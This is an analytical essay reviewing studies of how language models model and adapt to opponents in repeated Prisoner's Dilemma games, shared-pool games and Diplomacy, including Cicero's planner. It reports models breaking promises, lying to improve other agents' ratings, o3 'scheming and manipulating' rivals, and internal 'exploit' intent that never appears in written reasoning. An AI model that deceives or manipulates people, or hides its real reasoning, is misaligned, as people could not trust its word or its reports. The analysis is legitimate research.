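The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions about which of the five types the opponent was and which move the model would make. They recorded the probability of each answer. They also asked both questions before the reasoning started, so a trace of 60 sentences gives 61 readings of the model's belief about its opponent and 61 of its intended move.

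This table compares the readings before any reasoning with those at the end, in per cent:

| Opponent | Right opponent, before | Right opponent, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.7 | 87.8 | 27.1 | 83.3 |
| Always defect | 90.6 | 96.0 | 34.2 | 93.6 |
| Random | 0.0 | 26.1 | 32.0 | 86.8 |
| Grim trigger | 9.7 | 20.7 | 40.7 | 87.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3 | 51.4 | 71.3 | 35.2 |

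Reasoning seems to help against every opponent except tit-for-tat, but much of the improvement is a general shift towards defection. The best move is always to cooperate with tit-for-tat and to defect against the other three programs. Before reasoning, the model had a 27 to 34 per cent chance of defecting against each of the four. Afterwards, the chance was 65 per cent against tit-for-tat and between 83 and 94 per cent against the others. Against the random program, the model chose well even though it usually misidentified its opponent.

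The model's play against the program that always cooperates is better evidence that it used what it had learned. That program looks the same as tit-for-tat or grim trigger until the model defects and sees that the program keeps cooperating. The average probability the model gave to the right answer rose from 65 per cent in the first ten rounds to 98 per cent in the next ten, and the model's chance of defecting rose from 60 to 92 per cent.

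Within a round, belief about the opponent usually settled before the intended move did. The belief reading reached its final value a median of 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against constant defection, 40 per cent against constant cooperation and 88 per cent against tit-for-tat. The intended move typically settled only at the very end. For all five opponents, a change in belief predicted a later change in the intended move better than the reverse, most clearly for the two opponents that never vary their moves.

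The forced choices didn't settle early, which counts against the explanation that this model chose its move first and wrote the rest to justify it. The belief changed before the intended move did, but that order doesn't prove that the belief caused the move. Rereading the history could have changed each independently.

### How the model lost track of tit-for-tat

The model misidentified its opponent at the end of nearly half of its rounds against tit-for-tat, but in 94.6 per cent of those rounds it had been right earlier. In one example, it was almost certain for about seventeen sentences that it faced tit-for-tat. It then reread one of its own defections in the record, decided it was wrong about the opponent and moved towards defecting.

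That percentage probably overstates how often the model abandoned a settled view. When the model played against tit-for-tat, readings of its beliefs swung widely among five answers over dozens of sentences, so they would often land on the right one by chance. It would help to know how often rounds that ended with the right answer had earlier passed through a wrong one.

The short record also made the opponent harder to identify. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a program that always defects look the same after ten rounds of mutual defection, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily a reasoning error. The model had helped create this situation by defecting. As the games went on, the average probability it gave to tit-for-tat fell from 56 to 43 per cent, and its chance of defecting rose from 55 to 73 per cent.

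A good player would have tested the opponent. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, continued mutual defection is worth 1 / (1 − 0.7) = 3.33 points from that moment on. Suppose the player cooperates once, then defects. Tit-for-tat gives itself away by cooperating in the second of these rounds, and the player can then return to steady cooperation. Returning is worth 7 points, because the player earns nothing in the first round and then has a 70 per cent chance of reaching mutual cooperation worth 10. The whole plan is worth

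0 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.7² × 7 = 6.93 points,

a gain of 3.6 over constant defection. If the opponent always defects, the test costs 1 point. It is therefore worth trying if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is at least 1 / (1 + 3.6), or about 22 per cent. The model's average belief stayed well above that, although the average conceals a split between games in which it recognised tit-for-tat and games in which it had all but ruled it out.

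### Does the written reasoning cause the move?

To find out which sentences mattered, the researchers deleted them one at a time and ran the model over the remaining text. At each later position, they compared the probabilities for the next word piece with and without the deleted sentence. If p(w) is the original probability of a word piece w and q(w) is its probability after the deletion, the difference between the two is

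Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

where the sum covers every word piece the model could write. It is zero if the deletion changes nothing. Neighbouring sentences naturally affect each other more, so the researchers counted a link only when the effect was at least eight times the average for sentences the same distance apart.

In all these tests, the model reviewed the record, formed and checked an idea about the opponent, and calculated payoffs. When the opponent was easy to identify, about 31 per cent of the reasoning went into identifying it. In harder games, that share fell by half, and by the middle of the game nearly half of the reasoning went into backtracking and restating the record.

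But the deletion tests measured how removing a sentence affected later sentences whose wording was kept fixed, and the paper doesn't report how often a deletion changed the move. A sentence could shape the wording of the next one without affecting the move. A more direct test would be to replace "the opponent copies my moves" with "the opponent always defects", then let the model finish its reasoning and choose.

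Other experiments show that writing out the reasoning affects the move. In the named game tested by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, larger models always cooperated when they had to answer in one word and mostly defected after a chain of thought. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found a similar effect in repeated games with a record of 80 rounds. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated without written reasoning, but only 6.9 per cent of the time with it. The researchers chose the game with the largest difference for each model, so that figure is an extreme. The comparison also can't show which part of the reasoning mattered, or whether the model's stated reasons led to its choice.

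Written reasoning can also be incomplete. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube used a relative of the logit lens to see which words the model's internal activity favoured as it wrote. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in these readings 605 tokens before it appeared in the text. In about 74 per cent of all rounds, words related to "exploit" appeared in the readings but never in the written reasoning. The standard was generous, because a word counted if it was among the top twenty candidates anywhere in a long trace. Still, the words partly matched the opponent's behaviour. Words related to punishment were more common against tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which retaliate, than against the programs that always make the same move, although they were most common against the random program.

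This model's written reasoning is therefore useful but incomplete evidence of how a decision developed. The study tested one fairly small model against opponents that never learned or changed their rules. A larger model, or one with a longer record of the game, might settle on its move much earlier.

### Knowing the opponent and using that knowledge

Models that answer without reasoning can fail to use even simple information about an opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in games with random payoffs, against opponents that chose each move with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a linear formula to estimate that probability from the model's internal activity. Its estimates were more accurate than those the model gave when asked. In about 95 per cent of games, the best response to the formula's estimate would have earned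 more than the model's own play.

The models were failing to act on something like a simple count of the opponent's moves, which doesn't require a sophisticated understanding. A similar formula that used only the information in the prompt was nearly as accurate, because the probability that the opponent makes a given move is close to the share of times it has made that move so far. When the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different opponent, play moved in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The internal estimate therefore did influence the move, but only weakly.

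GPT-5.4 was worse at estimating what an adaptive opponent expected it to do than at acting on a correct estimate. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had it play hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins a round by matching the hider's choice and the hider wins by avoiding a match. Some opponents kept an estimate of what GPT-5.4 would do next, and the researchers knew that estimate exactly. When GPT-5.4 inferred the estimate from the record, its errors were about twice as large as if it had always answered 50 per cent. When the researchers supplied the correct estimate, GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 96.3 per cent of 54 decisions, up from 66.7 per cent with its own estimate.

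Using the estimate takes only one step of reasoning, since an opponent that expects a certain move will usually choose the reply to it. Even so, the experiment separates forming the estimate from using it, while a score combines the two. In hide-and-seek, a player only needs to know which of two moves is more likely, so a forecast of 51 per cent leads to the same choice as a forecast of 99 per cent. A model can therefore play well with a poor understanding of its opponent.

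The remedy that worked for GPT-4 doesn't work for every model. Xie and colleagues compared asking models for only their choice with asking them first for the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply. Against the most sophisticated opponent in this comparison, GPT-5.4's win rate was about 9 percentage points higher with the longer format when it played as hider, but it showed no clear gain as seeker. Qwen2.5-32B's win rate against win-stay, lose-shift was 27 to 32 points lower with the longer format, although the two formats ran under somewhat different conditions.

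### When a longer record reduces cooperation

A longer record should make an opponent easier to identify, but it can also keep the opponent's past uncooperative moves in view. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of record length with seven open models and four games of up to 500 rounds. The stated chance of another round was 99 per cent. Copies of the same model played each other and saw between 0 and 80 past rounds. Cooperation declined when the models saw more past rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

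In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it declined for only two of the seven models. These are the percentages of cooperative moves:

| Past rounds shown | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.1 | 96.9 | 100 |
| 5 | 36.2 | 93.6 | 99.9–100 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 95.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 94.3 | 100 |
| 40 | 12.3 | 91.3 | 100 |
| 80 | 20.6 | 85.3 | 100 |

The content of the record mattered more than its length. In a game about trusting a partner, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested.

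Liu and colleagues treat the decline in cooperation as a weakness, and it did lower the players' earnings. But a player that cooperates less after seeing more defections may be responding to evidence, or it may be following an unchanged rule. For example, a model might defect whenever the record shows a defection by its partner. If the partner went back to cooperating, that model would cooperate again after two rounds with the shortest of these records and after 80 with the longest. Matches against programs with known best responses would show whether the longer record made the models' strategies better or worse.

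With longer records, the models also wrote less about trust and future benefits in their reasoning, while their use of words about risk and betrayal stayed about the same. To test whether this affected cooperation, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. With an 80-round record, the trained model cooperated at least 95 per cent of the time in all four games. However, 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Nobody tested whether it would still cooperate with a partner that always defected.

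A longer record of the game can also make a model play worse. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2, playing a program that always defects, learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when shown only the last ten rounds, but when shown the whole game it gradually returned to cooperating, and it cooperated fully after round 50.

### Responding to several partners at once

Group averages can hide how players respond to one another. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) recreated a Prisoner's Dilemma that people had played on a large network, where each player makes one choice for all its neighbours. They called the moves Green and Brown. From nine open models, they chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to people's.

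On a regular grid, the model cooperated 29 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent, and in both cases cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But people differed from one another much more than copies of the model did. After a player had defected, having more cooperative neighbours had the opposite effect on the model from its effect on people. The model saw only the previous round, so the experiment tested its immediate reactions, not whether it could identify a longer strategy.

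*Cooperation Without Adaptation* compared models' responses with the best possible ones. In its shared-pool game, each of six players starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the contributions total less than 120 after ten rounds, everyone loses their remaining units with a stated probability p. Players who each contribute an equal share of the target keep 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is more than 20 when p is below one half. A group should therefore contribute nothing when p is below one half and reach the target when p is above it.

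Four of the five models paid almost the same amount at every risk above zero, and four paid even when the risk was zero and the money protected nothing. The prompt hadn't stated the players' goal, so the researchers tried another version that told each model that only its own final payoff mattered. These are the average units paid per player:

| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
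|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Some of the apparent failure to adapt therefore came from an unclear goal. When the goal was stated, Claude and Gemini stopped paying at zero risk, but they still paid an equal share at 10 per cent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

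The models responded more to their partners than to the risk, but not in the most profitable way. The researchers grouped each model with five programs that all followed the same rule. If the programs never pay, the group can't reach the target, and if they always pay 4 units, they reach it without the model's help. The best response in both cases is to pay nothing, but no model did so every time. A player that doesn't know its partners' rule might sensibly pay at first, so payments made after the outcome was certain are better evidence of a mistake. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost stopped paying by then, while Qwen3 paid another 8 to 12 units per game and Grok another 11 to 16.

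In separate questions, the researchers asked the models which plan would earn more on average, paying an equal share throughout or paying nothing. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their payments in the game hardly changed. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a very cautious player could give the same answers and still pay at low risk to avoid losing everything. Caution can't explain paying when there is no risk, but the researchers didn't ask which plan would earn more in that case.

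## General-purpose models playing Diplomacy

Nobody can calculate the best response in a full game of Diplomacy, so researchers have to look for adaptation in the models' messages, orders and results. Duffy and colleagues built software that lets ordinary chat models play full-press Diplomacy without the special training that earlier Diplomacy programs needed. They first released the study in 2025, using models from that year or earlier, and published it at the AAAI conference in March 2026. They conclude that the models showed strategic reasoning "beyond pattern matching", but their experiments also provide some of the best evidence that models were following patterns.

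### How a model receives the board

The software turns the map into text. For each territory, it lists the owner, any pieces there and the neighbouring territories, along with paths to the nearest foreign pieces and the nearest supply centres the player doesn't control. The prompt also includes past orders and their results, the year the game ends, and the model's own goals and private diary. The model rates its relationship with every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, and the prompt includes these ratings.

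Two of the published examples contain mistakes. One lists Tyrolia as a supply centre, which it isn't. The other lists the supply centres nearest to a Russian fleet in Sevastopol but leaves out Rumania, which is adjacent and unoccupied. If the models received descriptions like these, some of their bad orders may have come from errors in the text rather than poor strategy.

Each turn begins with three rounds of messages, in which all the models write at the same time, either to one player or to everyone. Each model then writes a private summary of what it agreed to, what it plans to do and whether it intends to keep its word. After that, it writes its reasoning and its orders. The software lists the legal orders for the model's own pieces, including orders to support each other, but not orders to support another power's pieces, which the model has to work out itself. If an answer is late, unreadable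 or invalid, the software prompts the model again, and if that fails, the pieces hold.

### The benchmark

Each benchmarked model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. The games ran until 1925 at the latest. The score was

years survived + supply centres + (1925 − year of victory, if France won),

with years apparently counted from 1900. A France that kept its three home centres and survived to the end would score 25 + 3 = 28. By the same formula, one that won in 1915 with 18 centres would score 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. These were the average scores, with margins that appear to be 95 per cent confidence intervals:

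| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Survival alone is worth 25 points, so the differences in skill are larger than they look from the scores. A France that survived without ever gaining a centre would score only 1.4 points less than Gemma-3-12B and 13.2 less than o3. The top six models' scores are too close for their ranking to mean much.

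Generally capable models tended to play better. The scores had a correlation of 0.65 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between chatbot answers. But a high score doesn't show that a model adapted. Each model played the same country against Devstral-Small in every game, so a single good plan would have been enough to score well.

### Broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also tracked whether four models kept their promises when playing France, using eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o read the messages and sorted promises into four kinds: defence (such as a non-aggression pact), neutrality, joint attack and support for another power's pieces. If it found several promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy judged from the orders that immediately followed whether the model had kept that promise.

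Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises, the lowest rate of the four, and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 per cent, the highest. The table shows the percentage of each kind that a model broke, with that kind's share of the model's promises in brackets:

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34.1 (7.9) | 25.3 (48.8) | 62.3 (25.6) | 74.4 (17.7) |
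| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 (14.7) | 10.4 (41.8) | 59.8 (25.2) | 65.8 (18.3) |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 (13.3) | 29.9 (30.4) | 61.6 (47.9) | 71.8 (8.4) |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 (27.8) | 23.2 (31.9) | 78.1 (5.4) | 76.0 (35.0) |

All four models broke promises of support and joint attack far more often than promises of neutrality. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood what they would give up strategically by keeping a promise, so they kept the promises that required little of them and broke those that would have limited their freedom most.

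A simpler explanation is that some promises are easier to keep by accident. Holding a piece can't break a promise of neutrality, and these models often held. But keeping a promise of support requires one exact order, and the software didn't list orders to support another power's piece.

Invalid orders also make promises of attack harder to keep than promises of neutrality. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the benchmarked models' orders. Suppose a joint attack needs three valid orders and each has a 14 per cent chance of being invalid. A model that intended to keep its promise would still fail 1 − 0.86³ = 36 per cent of the time. With a 6 per cent error rate, it would fail 17 per cent of the time. Errors at these rates can't account for all the broken promises of attack, but they may account for a large share. When an invalid order makes a piece hold, it helps the model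 keep a promise of neutrality.

The definition of a promise was also broad, because the first judge's instructions listed phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as possible implicit agreements. If a model proposed a joint attack and its neighbour refused, the first judge could have recorded the proposal as a promise, and the second could then have recorded a betrayal.

To check the method, Duffy and colleagues compared three judges on 50 messages, all of them GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness in their answers. The judges agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, which means their agreement was halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This check measures how consistent GPT-4o is with itself, so it can't detect a mistake that GPT-4o makes every time.

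Kimi-K2's overall rate of broken promises was high partly because almost half of its promises were of joint attacks, which every model broke often. If Kimi-K2 had made Qwen3's mix of promises but still broken each kind at the same rate, it would have broken about 47 per cent overall, compared with about 44 for Qwen3. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lower rate is harder to explain by its mix of promises, because it broke fewer promises of neutrality and defence than any other model.

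The private summaries could help separate betrayal from error, since each model had to state whether it intended to keep its agreements. A model that planned to support its neighbour but gave an invalid order made a mistake, while one that planned to attack the neighbour betrayed it. Duffy and colleagues don't make this distinction in their published betrayal rates. It would also be useful to compare the same orders with promises taken from a different game. If the models appeared to break those promises as often as their own, their own promises probably had little effect on what they did.

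Watching a model learn the game would also help show which broken promises are errors. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for changes in behaviour across more than 6,000 records of a model's play during training on full-press Diplomacy. If broken promises became rarer at the same rate as invalid orders, many of the early broken promises were probably errors.

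### Kimi-K2 against weak and strong opponents

The clearest claim of adaptation concerns Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Duffy and colleagues describe it as aggressive towards weaker models and restrained towards stronger ones, and illustrate this with two games.

In the first game, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In autumn 1906, France demanded that Italy pull back two armies and threatened to invade if it refused. Italy fully complied, but France attacked anyway in spring 1908, after noting in its diary that an army in Tuscany was well placed to move on Rome.

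In the second, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia. In the autumn of 1903, Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Turkey agreed, although it could still have defended itself. Russia took the city and moved on to Ankara, and by the autumn of 1905 it was taking Turkey's last centre. Kimi-K2 accepted defeat politely and passed Russia intelligence about Italy and Austria.

These games differed in the player's position as well as the opponent's skill. France was strong and expanding, while Turkey was fighting a stronger neighbour over its home territory. Even a player with no opinion about its opponent's ability would threaten more as France and plead more as Turkey. To isolate the effect of the opponent, researchers could replay autumn 1903 from the same position, with Devstral-Small playing Russia in some runs and o3 in others. Their software can already replay a single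 turn this way.

Duffy and colleagues point out that giving up Constantinople was also a bad move. No ceasefire on those terms was worth a home centre, so a change in the best move doesn't explain why Kimi-K2 changed its behaviour. The model may have been responding to the confident tone of o3's demands. The researchers initially called Kimi-K2's restraint a sign of "sophisticated opponent modeling", but the AAAI version drops the word "sophisticated".

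Another experiment shows that messages can change how a model rates another player while the board stays the same. Duffy and colleagues set up a game in which all six other powers, played by Mistral-Small, considered Turkey an enemy. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini each played Turkey and tried to improve these relationships during one turn's negotiations, with 20 trials for each method of persuasion. Lies and sincere apologies improved the ratings more than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The researchers did not measure whether Mistral-Small also stopped attacking Turkey.

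### o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages

o3 and Kimi-K2 had the highest scores in the benchmark, but their opponents regarded them very differently. o3 stayed on good terms with other powers even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships were holding it back by making it reluctant to take territory from allies. They therefore ran the same benchmark for both models without messages. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was 0.65 points with messages (p = 0.79) and 3.1 points without them (p = 0.021). The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good.

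One significant gap and one non-significant gap don't show that the gaps differ from each other. The published figures allow a rough test. A gap of 0.65 with a p-value of 0.79 implies a standard error of about 2.44 points, and a gap of 3.1 with a p-value of 0.021 implies one of about 1.34. The difference between the gaps is 2.45 points, with a standard error of

√(2.44² + 1.34²) ≈ 2.8.

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 38 per cent of the time. The result is compatible with messages hindering o3, having no effect, or helping it slightly. Many more games would settle which is true, but 20 games with o3 cost about $250.

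Even if the gap did grow, it might be because Kimi-K2 got worse. A player that wins concessions by threatening its neighbours can't do so when nobody can send messages. Each model's own change in score would show which explanation is right, but Duffy and colleagues report only the gap between the two models.

### What new instructions changed

Many of the models wasted turns by ordering their pieces to hold. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly forceful versions of the prompt to discourage this:

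1. The first told models to support their own attacks before helping allies.
2. The second added that "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" and that even failed attacks force enemies to defend.
3. The third declared "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", required the model to name the centres it would capture, and gave more examples of support orders.

Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9 per cent to 45.8, then 40.8, then 24.1 per cent. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the original prompt and 9 of 10 with the third version. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

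The rules, the map and the goal of 18 centres stayed the same throughout. A model that could already work out good orders from the position would have gained little from encouragement, so these results are strong evidence that the small models weren't doing this. *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, Every's August 2025 article about the project, calls this kind of help coaching. The term is fair because the people who wrote the prompts supplied the strategic insight.

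The result is weaker evidence of whether models react to familiar words, because the new prompts gave advice and examples as well as a more aggressive tone, and a model that follows good advice isn't just matching phrases. To find out whether the models used the advice sensibly, researchers would need to test them in positions where holding is correct, such as the last turn of a timed game for a player who is already ahead. A model that understood the advice would still hold there instead of simply obeying the prompt and attacking.

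There is some evidence that the orders became better as well as more aggressive. The success rate of moves rose with each new prompt for every model tested, whereas it should have fallen if the models had just moved their pieces at random. Some of the fall in holds may have come from fewer errors, because the software makes a piece hold when its order fails. Counting chosen holds separately from automatic ones would show whether it did.

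The original prompt wasn't neutral either. It included instructions to "Expand aggressively" and to avoid passive holds, although Duffy and colleagues chose it for the benchmark because they wanted minimal instructions that wouldn't bias the models. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how the models would play without instructions about style. Mistral-Small's 58.9 per cent seems to come from this prompt. If so, the model held on most of its orders despite being instructed not to.

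### Removing the record of past orders

Duffy and colleagues noticed that earlier orders tended to influence the models' new ones. They tested this by replaying a single turn many times with Devstral-Small playing all seven powers. When they removed the record of past orders from the prompt, more of the new orders succeeded.

That result would be surprising if the model adapted to its opponents, because past orders are the best evidence of whether a neighbour keeps its word, and a good player should do worse without them. Devstral-Small seems to have copied old orders that no longer fitted the position. Llama 2 had a similar problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its prompt included the whole game instead of the last ten rounds.

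But removing the record of old orders also shortened the prompt, which may have helped by itself. Duffy and colleagues found that orders succeeded less often when the prompt contained more information. Replacing the record with unrelated text of the same length would show whether the old orders were the problem. The measure also favours removing the record, because it counts an order as successful if the game engine carries it out. A model could give valid orders that leave it open to attack by a neighbour who betrayed it last turn.

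In the same experiment, the researchers added an explanation of support orders and twelve worked examples. The model's ordinary moves improved, but its support orders, which the examples were meant to teach, hardly did.

### Styles of play

Models also differed in ways that look like lasting tendencies. Duffy and colleagues used a program that detects emotion in text to score how aggressive each model's messages were over 20 games. Qwen3's score rose as the game went on, Kimi-K2's started high and levelled off, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small stayed low throughout. The models faced similar opponents, so the differences probably came from the models themselves, although some also won more territory, which gave them different reasons to make threats.

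For most models, a player with more supply centres rated the other powers as more hostile. This makes sense, because a leader close to 18 centres has to take territory from everyone else. But relationships usually began as neutral and became more extreme with time, so the trend could also reflect how long the game had been running. The exception was Claude Opus 4, whose ratings of other powers didn't fall steeply as it gained centres.

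That fits what people noticed in the public games that preceded the study. Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes a streamed competition among 18 models that the media company launched in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated its rivals, while Claude models often chose peace over winning. DeepSeek R1 told a rival, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." According to the makers' launch note in Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when losing.

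A player that stays loyal when loyalty is making it lose is following a disposition. These stories illustrate the idea well, but the makers chose them because they were entertaining and didn't count how often such behavior occurred.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared models' messages with those people had written in online games. The models' mix of tactics, such as apologies, compliments and discussion of specific moves, differed from people's. Further training on the human messages made the models negotiate more like people.

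### Is Diplomacy too complex to memorise?

Duffy and colleagues didn't test their claim that Diplomacy is too open-ended to memorise. A simple test would be to rename the provinces and powers on the standard map without changing any borders. The best orders would stay the same, so a model that played worse after the renaming would have been relying on the names.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) comes closer to a test by asking models to predict the results of orders that nobody had played. The researchers took 504 turns from recorded games and changed one player's orders, for example by choosing legal orders at random or making every piece hold. The models predicted the next board under both the original and the altered orders. In one version of the task, they also saw the other players' orders.

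Anyone who knows all the orders can work out the next board exactly. Models trained for the task predicted the effects of the changes much better when they saw the other players' orders, but models that were only prompted showed no comparable gain. This suggests that the prompted models weren't reliably applying the rules to the orders they were shown, which a player has to do to compare plans.

An unfamiliar map removes the most obvious source of memorised openings. Chan (2026), in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, with 46 territories and 27 supply centres. Chan tracked Han, the smallest state. In the 11 control games, 44.3 per cent of Han's orders were holds. Chan calls this an innate tendency to play defensively.

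Han's position may explain the holding just as well. Han begins with only two supply centres and has stronger neighbours, so attacking could be worse than waiting. Han didn't win any of the 41 games in the four main conditions. Comparing how often the same Claude model holds when it plays strong and weak states would show whether the caution comes from the model or from Han's position.

Chan's main experiment tested whether irrelevant text changes how a model plays. Before each of Han's turns, the prompt included a passage from the I Ching (an ancient Chinese divination text), a spread of tarot cards, or a general request to reflect. Over whole campaigns, Han held more often with the I Ching (53.7 per cent) and the tarot cards (61.2 per cent). But each condition was tested in a single campaign, and the players carried lessons from one game to the next, so an early accident could have influenced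 all the later games.

Chan then removed the memory and gave the model 40 fixed positions, with eight attempts at each for every kind of text. The hold rates no longer differed significantly. The tarot cards, which came with explicit advice such as to retreat, changed which moves the model chose, but over the campaigns its orders didn't follow the advice. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore followed this kind of text less than Mistral-Small followed direct instructions about holding, but this isn't a fair comparison of the models, because a sensible player should take strategic advice more seriously than a tarot card.

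Han kept between 96 and 100 per cent of its promises of peace, depending on the condition. This is hard to compare with the much higher betrayal rates of the 2025 models, because peace is an easy promise for a small, defensive state to keep, and Chan's figure excludes promises of support or joint attack, which the earlier models broke most often.

In an example game from *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.4, a newer model, kept to a plan that wasn't working. It stayed at five supply centres for 13 consecutive phases and chose "Secure Balkan Frontier" in 14 of 15 steps, even after its attacks had failed and it had lost Rumania.

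The researchers used this game to show the advantages of their own system, COS-PLAY, which reached six centres in its example. COS-PLAY also repeated itself, giving the same naval support order in 12 of 20 steps, which the researchers count as good coordination. Five centres is about average for seven players sharing 34. Repeating a plan is a fault only if a better one is available, and we can't tell from a single game whether GPT-5.4 had one.

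Rankings of newer models add little evidence on whether they adapt their strategy. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists Gemini 3 Pro first with 60 per cent, followed by o3 with 58 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 57. It doesn't describe the opponents or the number of games, so the small gaps may not reflect real differences between the models.

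## Diplomacy with imitation, messages or scoring changed

Researchers have also studied how play in Diplomacy changes when they vary one thing at a time: how closely a program imitates people, whether players can talk, or what earns points.

### Balancing imitation against calculation

Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, was the first AI system to play full-press Diplomacy at a human level. Unlike a general-purpose chat model, it used a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write messages and a separate planning program to choose moves. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* how the planner weighed what people usually do against what was likely to work.

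Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would choose move a in the same position, after the same conversation. The researchers estimated it from a large collection of online games. Let u(a) be the move's expected value. The planner assumes that a player picks the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a)u(a) − λ Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)].

The first sum is the average value of the player's moves. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the player's probabilities are from the human ones. The number λ sets how heavily departures from human play are penalized.

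At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another gains nothing, so u(a) − λ log [π(a) / τ(a)] must be the same for every move. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a)e^(u(a)/λ),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose people choose one move 20 per cent of the time and an alternative the other 80 per cent, and the first move is worth one unit more. At λ = 1, the probability of choosing the first move is 0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8), or about 40 per cent. At λ = 0.1, the extra value counts ten times as much in the exponent, and the probability is 99.98 per cent. At λ = 10, it is 22 per cent, close to the human rate.

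The value of a move also depends on what the other players do, so the planner starts with a guess about every player's policy, applies the formula to each player, averages the result with its earlier guesses and repeats.

For its own move, Cicero chose the option with the highest u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ set to 0.003. In the example, it would choose the rarer move if that move was worth at least 0.003 × log 4 = 0.004 units more, so a small gain was enough for it to depart from human habits. It used larger values of λ to predict other players' moves, which kept those predictions closer to how people usually play.

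Messages changed Cicero's moves by changing its predictions. In one published example, Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85 per cent chance that England's fleet would withdraw, and it pulled back its own. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90 per cent and attacked Edinburgh. When England agreed only on condition that Cicero leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies where they were. This was a sensible adaptation, because the board was the same each time but the replies were evidence about England's next move.

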